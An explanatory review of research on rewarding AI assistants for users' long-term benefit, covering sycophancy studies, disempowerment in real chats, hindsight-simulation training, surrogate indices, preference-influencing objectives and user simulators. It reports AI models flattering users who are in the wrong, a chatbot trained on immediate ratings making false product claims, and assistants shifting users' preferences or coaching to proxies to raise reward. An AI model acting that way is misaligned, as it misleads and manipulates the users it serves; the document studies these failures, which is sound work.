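In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied flattery in advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

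Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which the forum had blamed the writer. Half read a reply that took the writer's side, and half read one that agreed with the forum. When participants rated how right they were on a seven-point scale, those who read the supportive reply scored about two points higher than the others, a difference of 62%. They were also 28% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

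In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who talked to the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Flattery seems to raise both approval and return visits, so a developer who trained on return visits instead of thumbs-up ratings might well see the same pressure towards flattery, despite the longer horizon.

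The design of the live experiment weakens its evidence. Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and neither chatbot was an ordinary honest adviser, so some participants may have preferred the flattering one because the other was unfair to them. The experiment with imagined quarrels has less of this problem because its critical replies followed the forum's judgement, and the 13% difference appeared there too.

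Both experiments recorded what people said, right after one exchange, that they would do. They don't show whether anyone skipped an apology or came back to the chatbot a week later. Finding that out would take a trial that follows people over time. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* has three experiments with 2,405 participants and reaches much the same conclusions.

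In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person did afterwards.

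Severe cases were rare. In the most common kind, the assistant could distort someone's picture of reality, and this appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In one pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic interest and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. These conversations ran to 50 or 100 exchanges as users kept coming back for the next line, so a system that rewarded message counts would score them highly.

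Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations where users had left feedback. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate test with made-up prompts, a preference model (also called a reward model) sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, even though its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

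The ratings don't prove that users liked these replies because the replies were disempowering. People choose whether to leave feedback, and those with a painful personal problem may give positive ratings more readily than those debugging code. Cheng and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem by assigning replies at random. Sharma and colleagues add that people may simply have a strong wish to defer to someone. Together, the two studies make it likely that approval favours some replies people would be better off without, though neither shows how much harm follows.

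Because this kind of problem is rare, it is also hard to see in an A/B test. If an update affects one conversation in a thousand and raises the share of thumbs-up ratings in those conversations by 20 percentage points, the overall share rises by only 0.02 points. Training can still respond to the higher ratings, because a model can learn to treat people who seem upset differently from everyone else. Later experiments with simulated users test whether models learn to target people in this way.

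### The case for engagement

Despite these results, engagement has some value. People go back to things that help them, and a tutor whose hints drive students away after a week teaches them very little. OpenAI still regards thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Chai's star ratings fit that view. A developer might therefore trust complaints more than praise, although some users will complain when an assistant correctly tells them they are wrong.

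A second defence is that somebody has to decide what counts as benefit, and outsiders may decide badly. Perhaps the student needs those evenings for a paid job and has no plans that involve algebra. A company that withheld the answers for the student's own good would be putting its judgement above the student's. Sharma and colleagues argue that an assistant can disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, even if it means well. They also don't count every lost skill as a harm, such as when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars.

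This is a good argument against a fixed list of things that are good for people, but a weaker one for counting return visits. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' data sent messages that the assistant had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The users raised this objection themselves, but a log of return visits wouldn't contain it.

A simple model shows when engagement is good enough to train on. Suppose the engagement $E$ that a reply produces is the sum of its benefit $B$ and its pull $M$, where pull means everything else that brings people back, such as flattery or suspense. Both vary from reply to reply along bell curves, with standard deviations $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_M$ and correlation $\rho$. Choosing replies for high engagement raises average benefit when

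$$\operatorname{Cov}(B,E) = \sigma_B^2 + \rho\,\sigma_B\sigma_M > 0,$$

and lowers it when $\rho < -\sigma_B/\sigma_M$.

If benefit and pull are unrelated and vary equally, picking the most engaging of four replies, as Chai's app tried to do, raises benefit by about 0.73 standard deviations. Picking the most beneficial of the four would raise it by 1.03, so selecting for engagement achieves about 70% of the possible gain without measuring benefit. But if pull varies twice as much as benefit and their correlation is −0.6, picking the most engaging reply lowers benefit by about 0.13 standard deviations.

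An app for interactive fiction is probably close to the first case. Advice about a quarrel could be close to the second when the user is in the wrong, because the reply they most want to hear is then the least likely to help. A general assistant handles both kinds of conversation, often for the same person, so one rule for rewarding engagement is unlikely to suit both. The developer also can't estimate $\rho$ from engagement logs alone, and needs a separate measure of benefit for at least a sample of users.

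## Rewarding what users later value or gain

Developers can measure benefit separately by asking users again once the consequences are clear, checking whether they reached a goal, testing what they learned, or estimating how much more they can now do. All of these measures cost more to collect than clicks.

### Asking again after the outcome

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models to buy. The chatbot wrongly says that the first model has 8K resolution. The shopper gives the chatbot five stars, but would give it far fewer after setting up the television and finding that it lacks 8K. Researchers call the second rating hindsight feedback.

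Waiting for deliveries would slow training, and misleading real shoppers would harm them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore simulate what happens after the conversation. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works like this:

1. The chatbot answers the shopper's questions. It can see a table of the products' features, which the shopper can't.
2. A larger language model plays the shopper and decides whether to buy one of the three products or nothing.
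3. The larger model simulates the consequence, such as finding out whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. Knowing the outcome, it compares two such episodes and picks the one with the better service.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the replies that won these comparisons.

For the last step, Liang and colleagues tried two standard methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a reward model, as tuning on ratings of single replies usually does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

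The argument for hindsight compares two averages. Let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit the shopper gets from acting on that state of mind. An immediate rating and a hindsight rating estimate, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)],$$

where $b$ is what the shopper believes about the products and $P$ is the simulator's estimate of the facts. The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the shopper believe something false. It can raise the hindsight rating only by changing what the shopper does. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, as long as its errors don't depend on the chatbot's replies.

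The shopper's real benefit was scored as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and, for a suitable purchase, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. After PPO training on immediate ratings, a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71, so its simulated customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a benefit of 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B itself simulated the outcomes in place of a much larger model.

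Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots with 200 people. Both chatbots were built on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided what, if anything, to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

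| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An A/B test that used only the first rating would have found almost no difference between these chatbots. This is good evidence that hindsight can expose false claims. But people were shopping with an assigned requirement, and a missing feature is one of the easiest consequences to simulate. For the student with nightly algebra homework, the simulator would have to predict a month of practice and an exam. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations.

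The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that rewards after the first $N$ steps can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 per session, twenty sessions of hindsight could still miss up to 34% of the largest possible difference. Sixty sessions would reduce that to about 4%.

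### Learning from users' corrections

Real conversations already contain a little hindsight, because users try out a reply and come back to complain. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) train models on these complaints, an approach they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% repeated a request with some feedback on the last attempt. After the fifth turn, the share of these repeated requests rose to 83%.

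One version of RLHI uses the feedback to rewrite the reply. If a user asks for more detail, the model revises its earlier answer accordingly, and the revision and the original become a training pair. The model also reads the user's past conversations and writes a persona, a short summary of that user's preferences. Training then uses DPO to maximise the average of

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right),$$

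where $y^+$ is the rewrite, $y^-$ the original, $x$ the conversation and $p$ the persona. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training separates the two replies. Including $p$ lets the model learn that a rewrite suits one kind of user and not another.

The other version covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 replies, a reward model scores each one given the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the pair. If a user's history shows that they like statistics, replies with statistics score higher.

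Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model judge each model's replies against ChatGPT's originals as the user would. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of comparisons. Training on rewrites raised this to 52.0%, or 54.9% when the model was also given a persona while answering. Ten human judges preferred the two RLHI models to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

The users' corrections explain only part of the gain. A control model trained on fresh answers, written without seeing the feedback, reached 46.3%, so the feedback added about 6 of the 19.5 points. Jin and colleagues also discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples, and without this filtering nearly all the improvement disappeared. In the training data, they kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's, so some users may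 be complaining about faults that the new reply doesn't have.

A bigger limit for long-term training is that people correct only what they notice. The shopper who believes the claim about 8K has no complaint until the television arrives, after the conversation is over. A persona has a related weakness, because it records what someone has asked for. If the student has requested full solutions for a month, the persona will probably describe someone who likes them, and the reward model will favour giving more.

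### Goals reached and skills gained

A model can be rewarded for helping a person reach a goal, such as buying a television that meets their requirement for resolution. This reward is harder to earn dishonestly than a rating, because flattering the shopper doesn't affect whether the television meets the requirement. But it depends on stating the right goal. If a student's goal is to hand in tonight's worksheet, copying the answers achieves it. An assistant may have to infer a broader goal that the person hasn't stated, which raises other problems.

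A developer can reward an AI tutor based on how much better its students do on a test, taken without help, than similar students who didn't use the tutor. The tutor can't raise this reward by lowering students' expectations, but it can by drilling them on the kinds of questions on the test, so the test needs to change between rounds of training.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for assistants, includes a quicker check. A simulated user, typically a student on a university course, asks for guidance but not the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps without giving the answer away. A developer could run this check thousands of times a day. But it assesses only how the assistant teaches, so an assistant could pass every time without anyone learning from it.

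### Predicting a late result from early signs

Exam marks arrive too late to guide most training, so a developer may want to predict them. A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome, as doctors use tumour size to stand in for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\;X=x\,].$$

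Here $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ is the set of early measurements, and $X$ is what the researcher knew about the person beforehand. The researcher estimates $\mu$ from past records, then runs a short experiment and compares the average predicted outcome in the experiment's two groups.

Suppose that among last year's students, each extra point on a weekly quiz was associated with an extra half mark on the June exam, and each extra problem attempted alone per evening with an extra two marks. If hints raise quiz scores by six points and solo attempts by one per evening, the index predicts a gain of five exam marks, and this prediction is available before the exam takes place.

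The prediction is right on average under three assumptions. The two groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The link between early signs and late outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the past records. The third assumption, surrogacy, is the hardest to satisfy. It requires the treatment to affect the late outcome only through the early measurements. Among students with the same background, quiz score and number of attempts, those who had hints must do as well in the exam as those who had answers. Athey and colleagues point to research on class size, where this may not hold because smaller classes may raise later earnings through skills that standardised tests don't fully capture. Researchers can't check surrogacy from the two data sets, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome.

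Early outcomes can still sometimes predict long-term effects. Athey and colleagues had nine years of employment records from a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the later records from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using its first six quarters and the other sites' records. The predicted effect on employment was close to the estimate from Riverside's actual records, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

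Businesses have tested predictions over shorter periods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 14 days of data from 200 A/B tests at Netflix to predict results at day 63. Conclusions based on the predictions matched those based on the actual day-63 results about 95% of the time. But the predictions would have identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the day-63 results would have justified launching. Overall agreement can still be high when most changes make no clear difference.

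Unmeasured causes can also bias an index. People with more free time use a product more this week and are more likely to still be using it next year, so past data can make a week of heavy use look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how this can produce the "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises early engagement but lowers later retention.

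*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where twenty-six specialists from online platforms and universities compared their experience of such reversals. They agreed that reversals are rare overall but more common for changes in content quality. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it cut back to sending only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. Changing how a chatbot answers is arguably a change in content quality, so reversals may be more common for chatbots than they are overall.

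Training a model on an early signal can also make that signal a worse predictor of the long-term outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report a workshop participant's example of a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it starts sending a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up but no longer predicts activity on day 60, because the notification brings people back without giving them a new reason to stay.

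A tutor could do the same with the quiz by coaching students on its questions. If scores rise by twenty points, the index predicts ten extra exam marks, but the real gain may be zero. Surrogacy fails here because a coached student and a student who understands algebra can have the same quiz score but very different chances of doing well in the June exam. An A/B test usually compares a few changes that people designed for other reasons, whereas reinforcement learning searches a huge range of behaviours for whatever scores highest. That search favours behaviours whose benefits the index overestimates, so the agreement found at Netflix may not hold under reinforcement learning.

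Some evidence supports choosing actions with an index. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a customer-targeting policy optimised directly on the first months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy. With more than a month of data, an index built from such early signs gave estimates of the treatment's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on real 18-month revenue. Training a chatbot leaves far more room for error than choosing which customers to target. A developer who trains on an index would need to keep tracking some users of each new model until the real outcome is known, and refit the index when its predictions diverge from that outcome. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment.

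### When the assistant changes the person who judges

Someone has to decide what counts as good when using hindsight ratings, goals or personas. That was easy in the shopping experiments because the requirement for 8K never changed. But over months of use, an assistant may change what the user wants, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for AI systems that can influence their users' preferences. Suppose an assistant and a user have ten sessions, and in each one the assistant can either help plainly or try to influence the user. At first, the user rates plain help 5 and influence 2. After one influencing session, they rate influence 8 and plain help 3. Further influence keeps these new preferences in place, while a plain session restores the original ones.

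| Objective | How it scores a session | Total for plain help | Total for influence | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the user's preferences at the time | 50 | 74 | Influence |
| Final reward | By the user's preferences at the end | 50 | 80 | Influence |
| Initial reward | By the user's preferences at the start | 50 | 20 | Plain help |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the user would have had without the assistant | 50 | 20 | Plain help |
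| Constrained real-time reward | By preferences at the time, with any change to their natural course forbidden | 50 | Forbidden | Plain help |
| Myopic reward | By preferences at the time, one session ahead | 5 | 2 | Plain help |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the developer picks | 50 or 30 | 20 or 80 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences, none of which may lose out | Allowed | Forbidden | Plain help |

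Over $H$ sessions, influencing the user earns a total real-time reward of $2+8(H-1)$, compared with $5H$ for not influencing them, so real-time reward favours influence whenever there are more than two sessions. Final reward favours it even with one session, because the user judges every session after being changed. Hindsight ratings are similar to final reward. They protect a shopper from a false claim about a television, but not a student whose tutor has persuaded them that algebra is pointless.

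ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, takes its name from "Pareto efficient" and "unambiguously desirable". It first discards any policy that some possible version of the user would consider worse than the assistant doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a version of the user, $EU_\theta$ the expected total by that version's ratings, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ the policy of doing nothing. In the example, plain help stands in for doing nothing. From the remaining policies it picks one that no other improves on for some version without making another worse off. Influence fails in the example because the original user would give it 20 in total and plain help 50. If the original user rated the influencing sessions 6, both versions would prefer them and ParetoUD would choose influence.

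As with Bob, the same numbers could apply to a welcome change. The influencing sessions could be algebra lessons for a student who dislikes them today but would love them after one good evening. Objectives that forbid changing the student's preferences would then rule out good teaching.

The cautious objectives don't always prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises the satisfaction of his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. Maximising initial reward can also keep people's preferences from changing. If a user already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer records their preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep supplying those theories,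 and to draw the user back if they start to doubt. Recording the preferences again later may not help, because the user may ask for more.

Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either risks influence that the user may have good reason to object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only policy it permits. Their tiny examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows how every version of the user would rate everything. Real developers know much less, which makes choosing an objective harder.

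Their model can't directly express how someone feels about being changed. A student who signs up for a maths course has agreed to be changed by it in at least one respect. Asking people in advance which changes they would welcome seems a sensible addition to any of these objectives, although it wouldn't settle what to do when they change their minds. Penalising preference changes is another option, but it also requires a judgement about which changes to penalise.

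### Widening what the user can do

Empowerment methods try to avoid that judgement by rewarding the assistant for increasing the user's control over what happens next, whatever the user wants. *HumanAgencyBench* gives the usual definition, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and the future states of their environment:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

$H(S')$ measures how varied the possible futures are, and $H(S' \mid A)$ measures how uncertain the future remains once we know the person's action. If someone has four equally likely actions and each leads to a different result, their empowerment is two bits. If all four lead to the same result, it is zero. A student who can't do algebra has almost no empowerment in an algebra exam, because they will fail whichever questions they attempt.

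Nobody can list every future a real person might reach, so the methods estimate this quantity. AvE, a 2020 algorithm by Yuqing Du and colleagues, simulates many sequences of random actions from the present situation and records where they lead. These simulations, called random rollouts, are practical when a program can simulate the person's surroundings.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. When a language model can easily predict what a programmer will type next, the programmer isn't making much of a choice, but when prediction is hard, they have probably reached a decision that matters, such as how to sort a list of orders. The assistant learns to write the predictable code and leave the decision to the programmer. Training needs no ratings or guesses about the programmer's goal, so it can use large amounts of ordinary code.

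The method suits people who can already do the obvious part of a task. The routine steps of an algebra problem are also easy for a language model to predict, so an assistant trained this way might fill them in for a student who needs to practise them.

More generally, extra options don't always make people better off. If we just count options, forty nearly identical phone contracts score higher than four different ones. *HumanAgencyBench* mentions a related measure, called power, of how well someone could pursue many different goals. Power gives less credit to trivial options, but someone has to choose the goals and weight them.

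People also give up options on purpose. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a woman with health problems asks her assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. If the assistant agrees, she will have fewer options tomorrow evening, which would lower an empowerment score for that evening. But better health might let her do more over several years. Scoring the homework assistant raises the same problem, because a button that gives the answer adds an option tonight, while the skills the student loses by using it may not affect the score until the exam.

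## Building simulated users to train with

Whichever outcome a developer rewards, the assistant needs conversations to learn from, and real people can't supply enough of them. Suppose training updates the policy 500 times and each update needs 256 new conversations, or 128,000 in all. If each conversation covers a term of nightly algebra homework, every update has to wait a term for its results. At three terms a year, training would take more than 160 years. It would also expose students to every bad idea the assistant tried, such as persuading them that algebra isn't worth learning.

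Developers train the assistant with a user simulator, a model that plays the person's part. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) note that simulated conversations are cheap, easy to produce in bulk and avoid the risk of exposing people to a half-trained model. But the simulator determines how the conversation continues after each of the assistant's replies (the transitions of the Markov decision process), so an assistant trained with an unrealistic simulator learns the wrong things about how people react.

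The simulated callers used to train telephone booking systems followed rules. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes them as having a goal and an agenda of pending actions that determined their next move. A simulated user for a language model, however, must be able to respond to anything.

### Asking an assistant to play the user

The quickest way to build such a simulator is to tell an ordinary assistant model to act as a user. This requires no human data and is the most common method in work on training assistants. Suh and colleagues, for example, give the model a summary of what the user wants, tell it that it is role-playing a human, and ask it not to be too detailed.

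But developers have trained these models to be helpful, and a prompt doesn't fully undo that. In one test in *Flipping the Dialogue*, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer to its own question about 61% of the time. In another test, the assistant suggested doing something else, and GPT-4o dropped its original request in 29% of cases. It also hardly ever ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

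A simulated student with these habits would be bad for training a tutor. The model playing the student already knows algebra, so it might solve the problem when given a hint, and the tutor would learn that almost any hint works.

### Flipping the dialogue

UserLM, the simulator that *Flipping the Dialogue* introduces, learns from what people actually typed. An assistant model learns to write the assistant's side of a conversation. The UserLM team reversed this and trained a model to write the user's side, using 343,951 English conversations from WildChat. For a conversation with $K$ turns, training maximises

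$$\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log p_\phi(u_t \mid z, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where $u_t$ is the user's message, $a_t$ the assistant's reply, $\phi$ the simulator's parameters and $z$ a short summary of what the user wants. The last "message", $u_{K+1}$, is a marker that ends the conversation, so the simulator also learns when people leave.

GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the full conversations. Each summary gives the user's overall aim, so that a developer can steer the simulator towards a particular task, but leaves out the details, which the simulator would otherwise just repeat.

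The team measured how well each model predicted the messages of users in PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. The larger UserLM, with eight billion parameters, had a perplexity of 7.4, while the best prompted assistant tested had 20.8. An AI-text detector gave UserLM's opening messages an average 80% chance of coming from a person, compared with 90% for real users' messages and at most about 3% for those of prompted assistants.

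*Flipping the Dialogue* also claims in its abstract that better assistants make worse simulators. Some of its results support this. The larger of two Llama assistants predicted users' messages less well than the smaller one, and GPT-4o abandoned the user's role far more often than GPT-4o-mini. Other results are mixed. In both pairs, the larger model did better on three of the six tests of behaviour, though some of the margins were tiny. A safer conclusion, closer to the one in the paper's discussion, is that a stronger assistant isn't necessarily a better simulator. The larger version of UserLM did better than the smaller one on all six tests.

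Some of the drop in GPT-4o's success rate when UserLM played the user could come from UserLM being harder to help than real people are. UserLM passed on 77% of the information in the original task, compared with 85% when GPT-4o played the user. UserLM also often added demands that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain programming functions. Real users leave out information and add demands too, but the experiment has no human comparison showing how often they would do so on the same tasks.

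### Training the simulator by reinforcement learning

UserLM imitates WildChat users in general, but a tutor that practises over many sessions needs a simulated student who remains recognisably the same person. A model prompted to play a student may struggle with fractions in one message and handle them easily ten messages later. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured this drift by checking each line against the persona and against earlier lines, and by asking the simulator questions about itself. They then used these measures as rewards to train simulated patients, students and chat partners, which cut inconsistency by more than 55%.

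Rewarding consistency fixes an obvious fault, but a perfectly consistent simulated student can still be unlike any real one. Over a longer period, the reward could even penalise the simulated student for learning algebra.

Another weakness of imitation is that it treats the message a person happened to send as the only right answer, although the same person could have written many others. In HumanLM, a Stanford project, a simulated message can score well if it makes the same points in different words. The team also reports that leaving the user's profile out of some of the training produces a stronger simulator.

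Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, ask instead whether a judge can tell the simulated message from the real one, as in Alan Turing's test for machines. The simulator sees a user's earlier messages, a short description of that user and the current conversation, and writes the next message. A language model then compares this with the real user's message and gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulated message does. The reward is

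$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

A score of 4, which favours neither message, earns 0.5, while any score from 5 to 7 earns about 0.67. The cap removes the incentive to write messages that the judge rates as much more human than real ones, which happened in the team's early experiments.

The simulator first learns by imitation. It then trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the value

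$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely.

Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick out the real user's message from pairs containing one real and one simulated message.

| How the simulator learned | Chat: people picked the simulated message | Reddit: people picked the simulated message |
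|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then a similarity reward adapted from HumanLM | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward beat the similarity reward on chat but not on Reddit. The 57% result is also above 50% by more than the margin of error, so people found those simulated messages more convincing than the real ones, an outcome the cap was meant to discourage. Each test covered a single message that followed a real exchange, so it doesn't show whether the simulator could stay convincing through a whole conversation of its own.

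A score can tell a simulator that a message was unrealistic without indicating why. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, add written criticism. Their simulator, Ditto, trains as follows:

1. The model writes a draft, which may be one answer or its side of a conversation.
2. A judge scores the draft and explains what was wrong with it, for example that the simulated person was too polite.
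3. The model reads the criticism and writes a second version, which also gets a score.
4. GRPO compares drafts and second versions in one group. It treats each second version as a reply to the original request, so the model learns to write that way without the criticism.
5. A further update trains the model to make better use of criticism.

Sun and colleagues tested Ditto on ten tasks, including role play, reasoning about other people's beliefs and simulating users. Its average score was 0.726, compared with 0.533 for the same model before training and 0.663 for the much stronger GPT-5.4. Ordinary GRPO, without written criticism, scored 0.678, achieving about three-quarters of Ditto's improvement. On a test based on UserLM's, the criticism raised the score from 0.863 to 0.930. In the task closest to the homework case, the model has to reproduce the mistakes that school students make in mathematics.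 Ditto scored 0.56 and ordinary GRPO 0.58, so written criticism gave no advantage on this task.

### Persimmon

The start-up humans& built a user model called Persimmon and trained its assistant, Ampersand, against it. The company tests Persimmon in eight-turn conversations, where a score of 50% means the company's own judge can't tell the model from a person. humans& reports scores of 18% for the standard version and 48% for a version called Ultra.

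By that measure, Ultra is very close to a real user and the standard version is still easy to spot. But a score near 50% can also mean that the judge is bad at spotting differences. In Wang and colleagues' chat test, people did no better than chance at spotting the simulator trained only by imitation, yet a language-model judge rated the Turing-trained version well above it. Results from different judges and conversations are therefore hard to compare, and the figures from humans& would be more convincing if outsiders obtained them with a judge the company didn't choose.

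Even with a perfect judge, Persimmon could score well while always playing a patient and articulate student, because each conversation could look real although a class of such students would not. The score also doesn't show whether practising with Persimmon makes an assistant more useful to people, or whether Persimmon would react as a person would after months with the same assistant.

### Testing the assistant instead of the simulator

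According to Suh and colleagues, how to measure a simulator's quality is contested. In May 2026 they proposed judging a simulator by training an assistant against it and testing whether real people prefer that assistant.

The team started with the same small assistant each time, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, and changed only the simulator. All the simulators in the main comparison came from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the simplest version, that model followed instructions to role-play a user from the first message. A second version took its opening message from a real WildChat user and role-played the rest. A third added a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. For the last, they fine-tuned the model on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as the UserLM team had done.

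Conversations lasted up to five turns, as 91% of those in WildChat do. When a conversation ended, two other language models scored how well the assistant had served the user, and GRPO used the average of the two scores as the reward. These judges could see what the user wanted, but the assistant had to work it out from the messages.

The team tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations that had been held back. Each task has a checklist of about eleven things a good reply should do, and three judge models not used in training graded the replies. The team also paired every assistant with every simulator, including simulators the assistant hadn't trained with.

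In the test with people, 283 participants recruited online were each assigned to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They chose a topic from a list so that they could write about something familiar. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked the reply they preferred, and the conversation continued from it.

| Simulator used in training | Score with the simplest role-player (0–100) | Score with the fine-tuned simulator (0–100) | WildBench checklist items met | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
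|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% | – |
| Simplest role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with a real opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Role-player with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

Training with the simplest role-player raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but with people it did no better than the untrained assistant. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval: 54.3% to 61.8%) and the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

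Using a larger and newer model as the role-player did not significantly improve results on WildBench, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator did help. An assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter simulator beat the untrained assistant in 75.0% of comparisons, up from 68.4% with the 14-billion-parameter version. This fits the UserLM results, where size helped the model that had learned from real users but did not reliably help prompted assistants. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like the people it represents.

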